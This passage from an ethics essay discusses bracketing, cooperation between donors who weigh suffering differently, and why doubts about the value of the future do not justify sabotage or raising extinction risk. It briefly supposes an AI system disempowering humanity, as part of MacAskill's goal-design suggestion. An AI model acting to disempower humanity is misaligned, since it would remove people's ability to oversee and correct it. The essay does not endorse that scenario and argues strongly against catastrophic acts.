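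Bracketing doesn't rule out preventing extinction, because extinction would kill people alive now. If we were confident that a project lowered the risk, we could count those lives and compare the project with other ways of saving people. By Lewis's cost estimate, the best global health charities would be better value.

The result also depends on how we divide up the effects. Suppose we divide them by person. Almost any action changes who is born later, so some happy people would exist only if we bought nets, and others only if we granted the wish. The first group favours nets and the second favours the wish. Each can be expanded into a largest group, and these favour different options, so bracketing gives no answer. Kollin and colleagues suggest that dividing effects by regions of space and time may work better. We can then ask whether a region would go better under one option without tracking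 who lives there. But regions don't matter morally in themselves, so it is odd for the right choice to depend on them.

Dividing by region doesn't remove every conflict. Eating less meat would spare farmed animals, but wild animals might replace them. If we can't weigh these effects against each other, the group that includes the farmed animals may give us a reason to eat less meat, and the group that includes the wild animals a reason not to.

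### Work that several moral views support

People who choose different options can still gain by cooperating. Suppose two donors can each fund one project. The first donor counts happiness and suffering equally, and the second gives suffering priority.

| Project | Value to the first donor | Value to the second donor |
|---|---|---|
| General work against extinction | 10 | −4 |
| Work only on s-risks | 1 | 6 |
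| AI safety that also guards against the worst outcomes | 8 | 5 |

If each funds a favourite project, the totals are 11 for the first donor and 2 for the second. If both fund the AI safety work, the totals are 16 and 10. Agreeing to do this requires trust, because each donor would gain slightly by returning to their favourite if the other kept to the deal.

Such AI safety work could include preventing malicious traits in AI systems, making destructive conflict between them less likely and having independent teams check their goals. MacAskill adds that developers should choose goals that would lead a system to produce a good future even if it disempowered humanity. People who care mainly about the present generation can support much of this work, since it protects that generation too. But general alignment research has an unclear effect on the worst futures, so the donors would have to examine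 each project rather than rely on the AI safety label.

The two donors can also agree on targeted solutions. If a future would be happy except for a group of suffering digital workers, both donors would welcome preventing that suffering. Only the second might welcome preventing that future altogether, and the first would have good reason to resist.

### Why doubt doesn't justify raising extinction risk

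Doubts about whether survival would be good don't support making extinction more likely. If we are clueless about the long-run effects, they give us no more reason to raise the risk than to lower it, and the ordinary reasons against killing remain.

The reasons against causing a catastrophe that kills everyone are very strong. More than eight billion people would die, nearly all of whom want to live and have plans for themselves or their children. A disputed estimate of what may happen in distant galaxies gives nobody the right to override their wishes. Rights-based views, common-sense morality and most person-affecting views would condemn such an act, and it would also be a catastrophe on the total view if the future is good. If the person who caused it was wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

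An attempt to end all complex life would probably make things worse even by a pessimist's standards. The pessimist in the earlier example valued the human future at −5, an empty world at 0 and a future after collapse and recovery at −7, since the survivors might be poorer, more afraid of one another and readier to build dangerous weapons. If the attempt had a 5 per cent chance of ending all complex life and a 95 per cent chance of causing a collapse, its expected value to her would be −6.65, which is worse than the −5 she assigns to leaving things alone.

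Sabotage would also destroy the cooperation that people worried about suffering depend on. Governments and AI companies would have good reason to exclude anyone connected with it, and concern for digital minds or wild animals could lose influence for generations.

Prominent doubters and critics say much of this too. DiGiovanni argues against making extinction more likely. MacAskill thinks longtermists have focused too much on survival, but he denies that we should maximise the good by whatever means it takes. He also says that duties to people now living generally favour work on survival. Someone who doubts that preventing extinction does net good can work on something else without obstructing the people who work to prevent it.
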